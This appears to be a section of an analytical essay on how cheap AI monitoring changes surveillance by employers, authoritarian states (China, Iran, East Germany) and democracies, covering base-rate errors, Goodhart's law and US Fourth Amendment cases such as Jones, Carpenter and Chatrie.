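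Records the employer already holds have the same effect, unless the workers' rights cover them too. These rights are harder to enforce once training has begun. An employer can delete a chat log if it knows where all the copies are. But Ekelhart and colleagues explain that after a model has been trained on many people's logs, there is no realistic way to remove one person's contribution, and a successor model may inherit the skill without being trained on the logs. If the training went into a separate add-on to the model, though, the employer can delete the whole add-on. A collective right is therefore easier to enforce than an individual one, because nobody has to work out what each person's logs contributed.

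Old records may also lose their value. Ansari (2026), in *No Last Mile*, models a market in which more data on familiar tasks helps less and less, but new kinds of tasks keep appearing, so AI developers still need people. Workers who organise late would then still have something to sell, though how much depends on the job. Transcripts about a billing system lose most of their value when the company replaces the system, but a recording of someone using a dropdown menu could stay useful for decades.

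## How authoritarian states use cheap monitoring

Just as better monitoring lets an employer pay less for the same effort, it may let a ruler spend less to get the same obedience. Rulers who face no real elections have three main ways to prevent a revolt. They can buy support with jobs, pensions and public services, punish whole groups on suspicion, or identify their opponents and punish only them. Selective punishment requires by far the most information, so it becomes more attractive as monitoring gets cheaper.

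### The price of loyalty

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, shows how the detection probability q affects what loyalty costs. Let b be what a person gains from an act of dissent, and T what they would lose if the state caught them. Someone who weighs the two stays loyal if

T × q ≥ b.

Suppose joining a banned group is worth $1,000 to a teacher at a state school, and the only penalty is dismissal. If the police catch one member in ten, the job has to be worth at least $10,000 more than the teacher's next best option to deter the teacher from joining. If they catch one in five, $5,000 is enough. Doubling the chance of getting caught halves the benefits the ruler has to provide. The ruler could instead leave the benefits at $10,000 and deter people who value joining at up to $2,000.

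This is the efficiency-wage condition, qw ≥ e, with dissent in place of shirking. But a state can add prison to what a person stands to lose, so a ruler could offer few benefits and rely on harsh penalties.

The condition also shows why broad repression is a poor deterrent. If the state punishes a share f of those who stayed loyal, people have reason to stay loyal only if T × (q − f) ≥ b. When soldiers punish a whole village regardless of guilt, q and f are equal, so nobody there gains by obeying.

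*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) sets out a theory in which a ruler can't tell radical opponents from moderate ones. Radicals would demand a great deal for their support, but economic growth and public services can win over moderates. A successful protest usually needs both groups. A ruler with poor information therefore pays for clinics and pensions for everyone, which keeps the moderates from protesting and leaves the radicals isolated. Once monitoring can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them. Bribing them individually would work badly, because the ruler could stop paying once the danger had passed and the radicals could take the money and protest later.

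Both accounts predict that better detection reduces what a ruler spends on benefits, but they differ on arrests. In the simple condition, a higher q deters people, so the police may not need to arrest more of them. Xu expects more arrests, because the police can now reach radicals before they organise anyone.

### More arrests and slower welfare growth

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system for China's police that the central government approved in 2001. Its first phase, finished in 2005, linked population databases to ID checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. A second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012.

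The systems arrived in different places at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that didn't yet. After the first phase, spending on local police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties with a finished system, depending on the method. These budgets exclude the cost of the system itself. After the cameras arrived, each pilot county detained on average about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average for all counties was 0.13, so political arrests nearly doubled. That is about 60 extra arrests a year across all the pilot counties, though the human rights groups that compiled the lists of prisoners surely missed some.

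Welfare spending kept growing in counties with a finished first-phase system, but more slowly. It fell short by about 31 million yuan per county a year, and agricultural spending fell short by another 10 million, while security spending rose by 29 million. Education spending showed no clear change. The two shortfalls together exceed the increase in security spending, so the counties seem to have done more than move money between budgets.

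The spending figures cover only the two years after the first phase ended. Xu also identified the finished systems from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave to about 40 police bureaus for excellent work, and ambitious bureaus might have won bigger budgets even without the systems. That explanation is less likely because Xu found a similar rise, 6.9 percent, after weighting the other counties to match the award winners' earlier trend.

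By 2017 pilot counties were no longer arresting more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The other counties may also have caught up, since the pilots were meant to show them how the cameras worked.

### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI itself helps a government suppress unrest. The study combines 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, from a global database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between public-security bodies and facial-recognition firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang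 province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought facial recognition technology in response to unrest. When a prefecture, the level of government above the county, had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

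It is hard to tell whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police don't control. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a prefecture had unrest too. They then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places whose police already had more AI.

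A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about half. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI and cameras combined reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, presumably because nobody could look through all the footage. These figures apply only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, not to all unrest.

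AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect on unrest, and accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result. This is evidence against the explanation that prefectures that buy a lot of police AI are simply better run. But the purchases aren't random, as the weather is, so a local government that buys facial recognition may also be cracking down in ways the data don't record. If it also suppresses news reports, unrest will seem to fall more than it did. Beraja and colleagues think censorship is unlikely to explain the result, because they found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees.

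Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is consistent with software replacing some of the work of watching people.

The purchases also helped the firms that made the software. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Firms with such contracts were about three times as likely to start exporting as firms with contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest. Police contracts bring in money and can give a firm access to large amounts of government data, which it can use to develop other products. Spending on repression can therefore improve AI, which makes repression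 easier. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

Facial recognition didn't prevent the 2022 "White Paper" protests against China's Covid lockdowns, but it may have made further protests riskier. Police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and warned them at home, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

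All the contracts in *AI-tocracy* date from before LLMs were in wide use. Two of its findings probably apply to LLMs too: governments buy monitoring tools after a scare, and collecting records does little without a way to analyse them. The size of the effect may differ. Cameras recognise people who are already on the street, whereas an LLM can search for people who are still discussing whether to go, so a government might be able to stop a protest earlier. But people can change their words much more easily than their faces. An officer can also compare a matched face with an ID photo, but has nothing similar to check when software labels someone disloyal.

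### LLMs in censorship, policing and courts

China holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so they have a reason to make censorship cheap. Ryan and colleagues describe how Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built AI systems for their own platforms and now sell such tools to smaller firms. Baidu's version screens text, images, audio, video and live streams, and can block a post, slow its spread or hold it for human review. Tencent's can also monitor group chats and announcements on workplace platforms.

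Older filters relied on lists of forbidden words, which people learned to avoid. The Chinese for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship, sounds like the Chinese for "river crab", so people wrote "river crab" instead. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider reports in *AI in an iron grip* that modern AI can recognise such wordplay, and that companies now need humans only to train the systems and decide the most complex political cases.

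Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and reached a different conclusion. They agree that AI now does much of the censorship, but found that companies still want people who can interpret satire, coded speech and shifting political sensitivities. The advertisements are better evidence than The Insider's general claim, for which it gives no figures. But they are older, and the need for human censors may have fallen since.

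Human reviewers are also useful for languages that most models read badly. Few customers would pay for a model that is good at Uyghur or Tibetan, so companies have little reason to build one. The Chinese state is itself funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, for the stated purpose of monitoring what people write and say in those languages. It is already testing some of them.

Police forces have been quick to announce that they use LLMs. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou said it had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "City Brain", a system that pools data from across the city. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. It is unclear how much of this is in daily use. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative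 AI in these systems is at a relatively early stage.

LLMs are also reducing the work of deciding what to do with a suspect. By October 2024, 89 Chinese judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had adopted a model from the company iFlyTek. In Anhui province, a system from the same company reportedly cut the time prosecutors need to review theft, injury and driving cases by 50 to 70 percent. Shanghai's system recommends whether to prosecute, and a prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice has to do the extra work of explaining why and filling in an approval form. Chinese courts already showed defendants little leniency, acquitting only 418 people in 2024, so the larger change may be that the same number of prosecutors can handle many more cases.

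A person linked to Chinese law enforcement regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and silence China's critics at home and abroad, according to CyberScoop. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI banned the account and published the case in February 2026.

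The operations involved hundreds of employees and thousands of bots, according to The Insider. OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT helped with the paperwork, but the effort still needed many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly found that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. The evidence comes from one account, though, and an official writing status reports has a reason to make the operations sound impressive.

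Reports by OpenAI and by Ryan and colleagues show that Chinese officials and companies use these LLM tools, but neither group measured whether the tools reduce dissent.

### What informants cost East Germany

The Stasi's informants did lasting damage to the places they spied on. Lichter and colleagues measured this damage by comparing parts of East Germany that had more informants with parts that had fewer. Because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that were already troubled, they compared areas on either side of administrative borders, where other conditions should be similar. They also used a statistical method called an instrumental variable to isolate differences in spying that were due to how the Stasi was organised.

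After reunification, people in areas with heavier spying trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. An earlier 2016 version of the study found that heavier spying also reduced social activity and led more people to move away during the 1990s and 2000s.

Software might damage trust between people less than informants did. In East Germany any friend or colleague could be an informant, so people had reason to be wary of everyone. If software scans their messages instead, people have reason to be careful about what they write, but less reason to suspect the person they are writing to. Trust in institutions could still suffer just as much once people realise that the state is monitoring their messages.

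Xu argues that today's dictatorships seldom build a large secret police like the Stasi because it harms trust and growth and might turn against the ruler. Digital surveillance needs fewer people and is easier to hide. If it also doesn't harm the economy, rulers will have one less reason to limit surveillance.

### Buying a system and getting results

Few governments could afford a secret police force like the Stasi, but many can buy cameras and the software for them. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. Russia also exports surveillance technology. It helped an Iranian mobile operator develop a system for intercepting communications, and a Russian facial-recognition tool has appeared in Iran, according to The Insider.

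In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network reported that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria alone had spent over $470 million, or about $2 per person. The journalist Bencherif, who describes the study in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, says that Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment and that other parts came mainly from Israeli firms.

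A state can spend money on AI monitoring without getting a working system. The Insider reports that Russia has about 15 million video cameras, but that only 7 percent of them were connected to AI in May 2026. The government plans to link cameras across the country to a single AI-run platform for an estimated $24 million. That is about $1.60 per camera, enough for a general-purpose model to process little more than an hour of footage from each. Russia's security service, the FSB, also ordered a system to identify activists from news coverage and predict protests. The contractor, which had won large state contracts through its ties to former officials, never finished it.

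Even a working system may not serve its stated purpose. African governments usually justify the cameras as a way to fight crime, but the March 2026 study found little evidence that they reduce it. Bencherif argues that they serve to suppress protest, pointing out that they cluster where opposition parties organise and where people have protested before. This pattern is suggestive, but opposition parties and protesters often choose busy city centres, where governments would probably put cameras anyway. Bencherif also says that many protests never form because the organisers know the state has seen them. That is plausible but hard to check, since there are no records of protests that never happened.

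The Chinese results may not apply to these countries. China's police had ID databases covering the whole population, software to search them and officers to act on the matches. A government that buys cameras without the other three is much like the Chinese prefectures where cameras alone had no detectable effect on unrest.

The spread of LLMs will be harder to track than the spread of cameras. A ministry that already stores its citizens' messages could download a DeepSeek model and use it to read them without signing an export contract that researchers could count.

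## Errors, evasion and false reports

A government that reads everyone's messages with a downloaded model still has to decide whose messages are worrying enough to act on. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no government can get this decision right. Such software typically gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to set the score above which the police step in. The police will punish many innocent people, who then resent the state, if the threshold is low, and miss real opponents if it is high.

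Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI won't end it, because real opponents are rare, people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and officials distort the data.

### Ten threats in a million people

A false positive is an innocent person or harmless act that a system flags. The ratio of false positives to correct flags depends on the base rate, which is how common the system's target is in the population searched.

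Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 percent accuracy. Suppose this means that it flags 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It would then flag about 10 threats and 1 percent of the others, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat. If each case took an officer a day to investigate, checking them all would keep about 40 officers busy for a year.

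The police could raise the threshold. The table shows the results they would get if threats' scores and innocent people's scores followed separate bell curves of the same width.

| Innocent people flagged | Threats flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 |

On these numbers, the police could spare 9,900 innocent people by missing about two more threats, which seems worthwhile even for a ruthless government. But bell curves make the software look better than it is. In a real population, some innocent people, such as a novelist writing about a coup, may score as high as someone planning one, so the number of innocent people flagged would probably fall more slowly.

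### How much a second check helps

A second check can change this arithmetic by lowering the error rate. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change it, but that is true only if the error rate stays the same. Suppose another test, also 99 percent accurate, examines only the people the first one flagged. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 100 innocent people remain flagged. A third such test leaves about one, and the three together still catch, on average, 9.7 of the ten threats.

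If half of the 10,000 innocent people look guilty on every test, further tests will clear nearly all of the others, but about 5,000 will remain suspects however many tests the police run. The value of better AI therefore depends on how closely errors are correlated across tests and how much a further check costs.

Two models that read the same messages will probably both flag the novelist. A check against different records, such as where the person travelled or whom they paid, is more likely to clear them. An interview by a competent officer may be better still, but 10,000 days of officers' time cost $2.4 million at $30 an hour. Rereading a month of each person's messages with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $16,000 at the prices and volumes used earlier. Rereading is the cheapest of the three checks, but also the most likely to repeat the first mistake. AI helps more when a state already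 holds several unrelated kinds of records on the same people and can have a model compare them.

Some prediction errors would remain after any number of checks. A person who has not yet decided to join a protest has left no record of a decision, and may join only because a friend calls that evening. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is well supported for predictions of this kind, but they overstate it when they call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", because the mathematics sets no minimum error rate.

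### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a threshold in use is China's Health Code, a phone-based system that gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the Covid pandemic. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home, often without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. They argue that such errors fed the anger behind the White Paper protests of November 2022. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of Covid rules since the pandemic began, while its police pursued some of the protesters. They call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

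This is weak evidence about errors in AI. Lockdowns also confined people whose codes were correct, and those people had as much reason to be angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that economic strain also pushed the government towards easing.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, and customers who travelled there to withdraw their savings found that their health codes had turned red. Officials in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, had deliberately given red codes to 1,317 customers, 871 of whom were not in the province, according to *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the state newspaper China Daily's account of the official investigation. The authorities dismissed one official from his posts and gave four other people lighter punishments.

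Three weeks later, more depositors reported red codes. Many said the codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

The depositors were an identifiable group, so officials could control them easily, at least for a while, without predicting who might cause trouble. But people also learned that a health warning could be a lie, and local officials, trying to avoid one scandal, caused a larger one that the central government had to deal with.

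### Finding people after a protest

Identifying someone already on file is much easier than predicting which unknown person will become a threat, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept. The police response to the White Paper protests shows how much a state can do with identification alone.

One protester in Beijing, Zhang, wore a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket to lose the officers following him. The police called the next day and told him his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported. They let him off with a warning, but he was terrified and expected it to be very hard to get people back on the streets.

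The police had an advantage here because they started with a place and a time. Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches one person in a million. A search of 100 million faces then produces about 100 wrong candidates. If only one person in 10,000 had a phone near the protest, the chance that at least one of these 100 people did is roughly 1 percent. Combining face matches with phone locations helps because the errors in one are mostly unrelated to the errors in the other.

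Neither record shows why someone was there. A Chinese lawyer who took calls from protesters and their friends said many callers from Beijing had only walked past the site and couldn't understand why the police had contacted them, according to Channels TV (2022). A mistake like this wastes only the time the police spend on a phone call. It may even help them, since a passer-by who gets such a call will probably stay well away from the next protest.

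### Iran's cameras

In Iran, the government had trouble punishing people it could detect easily. Women there must cover their hair in public, and after the mass protests of 2022 the authorities installed AI cameras to catch those who didn't. They also used phone trackers and an app through which police and civilians could report unveiled women in cars. The authorities said that in three months of 2023 they had sent a million warning texts, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the judiciary, according to the media scholar Blout. Still, more and more women went unveiled, and the authorities hesitated to make mass arrests. A journalist told Blout that there were "just too many of them."

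If a tenth of a population of one million breaks a rule, a 99 percent accurate test flags 99,000 offenders and 9,000 innocent people, so 92 percent of its flags are right. But no police force can arrest a tenth of the population. Monitoring is therefore most useful against a group that is large enough for most flags to be right but small enough to punish.

The cameras also failed to prevent the uprising that began in December 2025, when people angry about the economy protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that extreme violence, not technology, kept the regime in power. On January 8 the government cut internet, mobile and landline connections, and the killing escalated soon afterwards. The government later announced 3,117 deaths, while a human rights organisation estimated more than 7,000, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international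 fact-finding mission* (2026). Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Surveillance was more useful to the Iranian government after the protests than during them. An activist who tracks detentions said the authorities were using footage from streets, shops and drones to trace protesters to their homes and workplaces, according to CBS News' *Arrests of protesters continue to roil Iran weeks after demonstrations, government crackdown* (2026).

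Iran has software suited to this. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) describes leaked contracts for FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition program. One licence, costing about €80,000, covered searches of stored images and video, so security forces could wait until the streets were quiet before making arrests. Nobody has been able to verify that they used it in January.

Rights groups estimate that the authorities arrested more than 50,000 people. If a million people protested, that is about one in twenty, so a protester's chance of being caught was low even after a huge sweep. The government made up for this with terrible penalties. In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reported that many Iranians thought fear was keeping people off the streets. The killings and executions alone could explain that fear, so it is hard to say how much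 the surveillance added.

### When a regime accepts the errors

The dilemma matters less to a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people. Human Rights Watch (2026) recorded the account of a detainee's relative in Iran, who recalled officials telling families, "They are criminals, if they weren't, we would not have arrested them". The country's prosecutor general declared all the protesters guilty of "enmity against God", which carries the death penalty.

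The loyalty condition from the previous section, T × (q − f) ≥ b, suggests that some false positives do such a regime little harm. With the 99 percent accurate test, the state punishes 99 percent of dissenters (q) and 1 percent of loyal people (f), so obeying still cuts a person's chance of punishment by 98 percentage points.

The resentment these errors cause does the government more harm. If each of the 10,000 innocent people has 20 close friends and relatives, up to 200,000 people in a population of a million know someone the state punished for nothing. They may become much more willing to join a protest, which raises b. This is a serious problem for a government that imprisons everyone its software flags, but less so if it starts with a phone call.

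### Goodhart's law

The second objection to perfect control is that people adapt. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

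A pattern used to identify people breaks down once they have a reason to change their behavior. For example, a slogan common among protesters is a good way to identify them until the police start arresting people for using it. Careful protesters then stop using it, and the police mostly catch careless people and people quoting it for other reasons.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that models trained on past behaviour always lag behind current behaviour, so governments have to keep retraining them. LLMs weaken this argument because they can often work out a new code word from its context, and an official can change an LLM's instructions in a few minutes without retraining it.

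AI models cannot read conversations that leave no record, so people who move their discussions away from monitored channels may escape detection. But they also find it harder to reach strangers. After the White Paper protests, many participants deleted the foreign apps they had used to coordinate, Deccan Herald reported. This kind of evasion protects the individual, but it also achieves much of what the government wants by making it harder to organize.

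### What officials tell the ruler

Officials also have reasons to distort the data given to the software. Local governments in China answer to Beijing for keeping order. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials may hide incidents when their superiors want to see stability, or exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell the software also have a reason to overstate its accuracy.

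Suppose local police have recorded every persistent petitioner as a threat. A model trained on their files will learn to flag petitioners. It will also score very well, perhaps 99 percent, when its makers test it against the same files, because that test measures only how often the model matches the police's judgments.

Coerced confessions make the problem worse. Human Rights Watch reviewed 139 confessions that Iranian state media had broadcast after the January protests, and describes them as forced. If everyone who is arrested confesses, every arrest looks correct, and the ruler can't learn how many innocent people the system flags, which he needs to know to choose a sensible threshold.

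Cheap AI could let a central government bypass its local officials by reading citizens' posts directly. This might well reveal a corrupt mayor or a food shortage that local officials had concealed. It works less well for measuring loyalty, because people who know that the government reads their posts will pretend to be content, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Even with an excellent record of what people dare to write, a ruler could have little idea what they would do if a protest began.

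### The same failures at work

Employers run into the base-rate problem when they look for rare misconduct. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 messages sent each day by the 1,000 employees in the earlier example leak confidential information. A model that correctly classifies 99 percent of leaks and 99 percent of harmless messages would flag the ten leaks and about 1,000 harmless messages. Checking them would cost about $2,500 a day, as calculated earlier, or $250 for each leak found. That is a low price for finding a leak about a new product, but far too much to spend on finding a rude joke.

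False flags also add up over time. If a system wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent messages, and the errors are independent, an employee who sends 100 innocent messages each day has a 63 percent daily chance of at least one false flag. In an office where everyone sends that many, a manager who treated a single flag as grounds for suspicion would suspect most of the staff within a day.

Idleness is different because it is common. If 200 of the 1,000 employees are idling, a test with the same accuracy flags 198 of them and eight others. Ordinary productivity monitoring is more likely to fail because workers satisfy the metric and neglect the task than because false alarms outnumber correct ones.

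Suppose a support agent spends six hours a day on calls and solves one problem in each ten-minute call, for a total of 36. The firm then starts to reward short calls, so the agent cuts each call to five minutes and solves only 40 percent of the problems. The dashboard shows 72 calls, twice as many as before, but the agent now solves only about 29 problems a day.

In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) summarise research that found call-centre workers had manipulated their call records in various ways. For their own study, they analysed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance and interviewed ten workers and managers. One post describes people in warehouses, delivery and call centres who sacrifice quality and safety because their employers discipline anyone slower than average. When everyone speeds up, the average rises and workers are under pressure to speed up again.

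The posts are good evidence that this happens but poor evidence of how often, because 78 of the 200 came from r/antiwork and r/WorkersStrikeBack, two forums with a political lean where contented employees presumably seldom write.

Managers can distort the results too, because their own bosses judge them by the same dashboards. Sum and colleagues cite a study of teachers who used surveillance technology on their students while supervisors and parents watched the teachers. The teachers chose which data to highlight and which to leave out. A sales manager whose bonus depends on a team's "engagement score" has a similar reason to discourage difficult conversations on monitored channels, so the firm may learn that a product is failing from its customers rather than its staff.

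### Whether LLMs close the gap

LLMs can assess the content of work, so deadneurons expects them to end tricks like the mouse wiggler. Faking a useful report is harder than moving a cursor, and in some jobs doing the work properly may be the easiest way to produce something convincing.

But workers have LLMs too, and a program that can judge a report for a few cents can usually write a plausible one for a similar price. In the caption-writing experiment described earlier, people who expected ChatGPT to grade them pasted in text twice as often as people who expected a human grader.

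An employer can do more about evasion when the AI model judging the work can check it against something the worker doesn't control. The model can run code to see whether it works, or compare a claimed client visit with the client's own emails. But when a strategy memo's advice won't prove right or wrong for three years, the model can judge only whether the memo resembles good ones, and workers can learn to imitate those.

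The deadneurons post predicts that workers who are judged closely will also avoid risks, stop admitting uncertainty and stop helping colleagues in ways the system can't detect. It offers no data for this, but the prediction follows from Goodhart's law. An LLM could give workers credit for helping colleagues in a chat, but some would then move their help to the chat to get credit, and others would offer help that nobody needed.

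An employer could make the monitoring harder to game by keeping the criteria secret and changing them often. But honest workers wouldn't know what their employer wanted either, and anyone marked down would have no good way to show that the model made a mistake.

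## Government surveillance in democracies

Police in a democracy usually need a judge's permission to search a home or tap a phone, but they have mostly been free to follow someone down the street. Few people worried about this because following one person for weeks took a team of officers. Cheap tracking removed that practical protection without any change in the law.

### What it cost to follow a car

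Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to track one suspect around the clock for 28 days. An agent's time cost about $50 an hour. Covertly following a suspect's car took five cars, so that one could stay behind him whichever way he turned.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
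| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device attached to the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

Most of the $240 for GPS pays two agents to install and remove the device. Other phone companies charged more than Sprint, up to $2,800 for the four weeks. The money for one covert car pursuit would pay to track 770 cars by GPS or, at Sprint's price, 6,160 phones.

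The high cost of surveillance protected people only imperfectly. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. But the Army could not have followed them all. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, covertly following 100,000 people by car for four weeks would cost $18 billion, while tracking their phones through Sprint would cost $3 million.

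Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts replace the lost protection with a legal one. Under their rule, police who use a new technique that costs at most a tenth as much as the old one would be conducting a search and would normally need a warrant. The rule would cover GPS tracking but not the beeper, which costs about two fifths as much as following a suspect with five cars. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule could also miss gradual change, because three successive fivefold price cuts make a technique 125 times cheaper though none reaches tenfold. To catch this, a court would have to compare prices with a fixed starting point.

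Their figures include only the cost of collecting location data, not the cost of reviewing it, which AI has often cut by much more than a factor of ten. If courts applied the tenfold rule to reading records as well as tracking people, having a model read records could count as a new search even when an agency already held them lawfully.

### From Jones to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence, and a judge should grant one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't limit police actions that don't count as searches, so the main cases are about what counts as a search.

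In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to use a beeper to follow a car without a warrant, because anyone on the road could have seen where it went. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that agents had conducted a search when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The majority opinion relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device, but five justices thought that tracking the car for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, long surveillance was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". After the ruling, according to a news report that Bankston and Soltani cite, the FBI often replaced a GPS device with a team of six to eight agents.

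In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained phone company records, without a warrant, showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people who give information to a company, such as a bank, lose Fourth Amendment protection for it. The court refused to apply the rule to a week or more of phone locations, because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid generating them. The records would also let police reconstruct anyone's past movements without having chosen in advance whom to follow.

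The latest case began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in May 2019. Police had witnesses and footage of a man who seemed to be talking on a phone, but no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in an area at a given time. Google first gave them anonymised locations for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour window. It then provided more detailed movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

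In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they obtained data from Google's Location History service. The service had logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Justice Elena Kagan answered that two hours can show who went to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that police were picking those hours out of a complete record, which she called "a virtual panopticon". Justice Samuel Alito dissented, partly because he thought the period too short. This is consistent with his opinion in *Jones*, which had stressed the cost of surveillance but accepted brief tracking on public streets.

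Geofence warrants also show how quickly police adopt a cheap technique. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Since July 2025 it has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Google's decision about where to store the data therefore stopped police from searching it this way a year before the court ruled.

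The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. A lower court still has to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable, and prosecutors may be able to use the evidence anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

### Buying records instead of demanding them

American agencies can often avoid the warrant requirement by buying personal data from data brokers. This "commercially available information" includes locations collected by phone apps, browsing histories and purchase records. The agencies maintain that they need no warrant to buy data because *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records.

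The Pentagon admits that it buys such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security lists several purchases revealed by the press and members of Congress. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. If each record takes 20 tokens, Muse Ember, the cheap model priced earlier, could read a day's additions for about $200,000. The Pentagon could afford that, but filtering the records first would cost less.

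*Chatrie* weakens one argument for these purchases. Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and checking the weather on an app is as ordinary as using Google Maps. But the case concerned data that police had demanded, and an agency can still argue that it forced nobody to sell. It can add that advertisers and foreign governments may buy the same records, though advertisers can't arrest anyone. Whether the agency buys the data or demands it hardly matters to the person tracked, since the agency learns the same things either way.

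The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped US federal agencies from buying some kinds of data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

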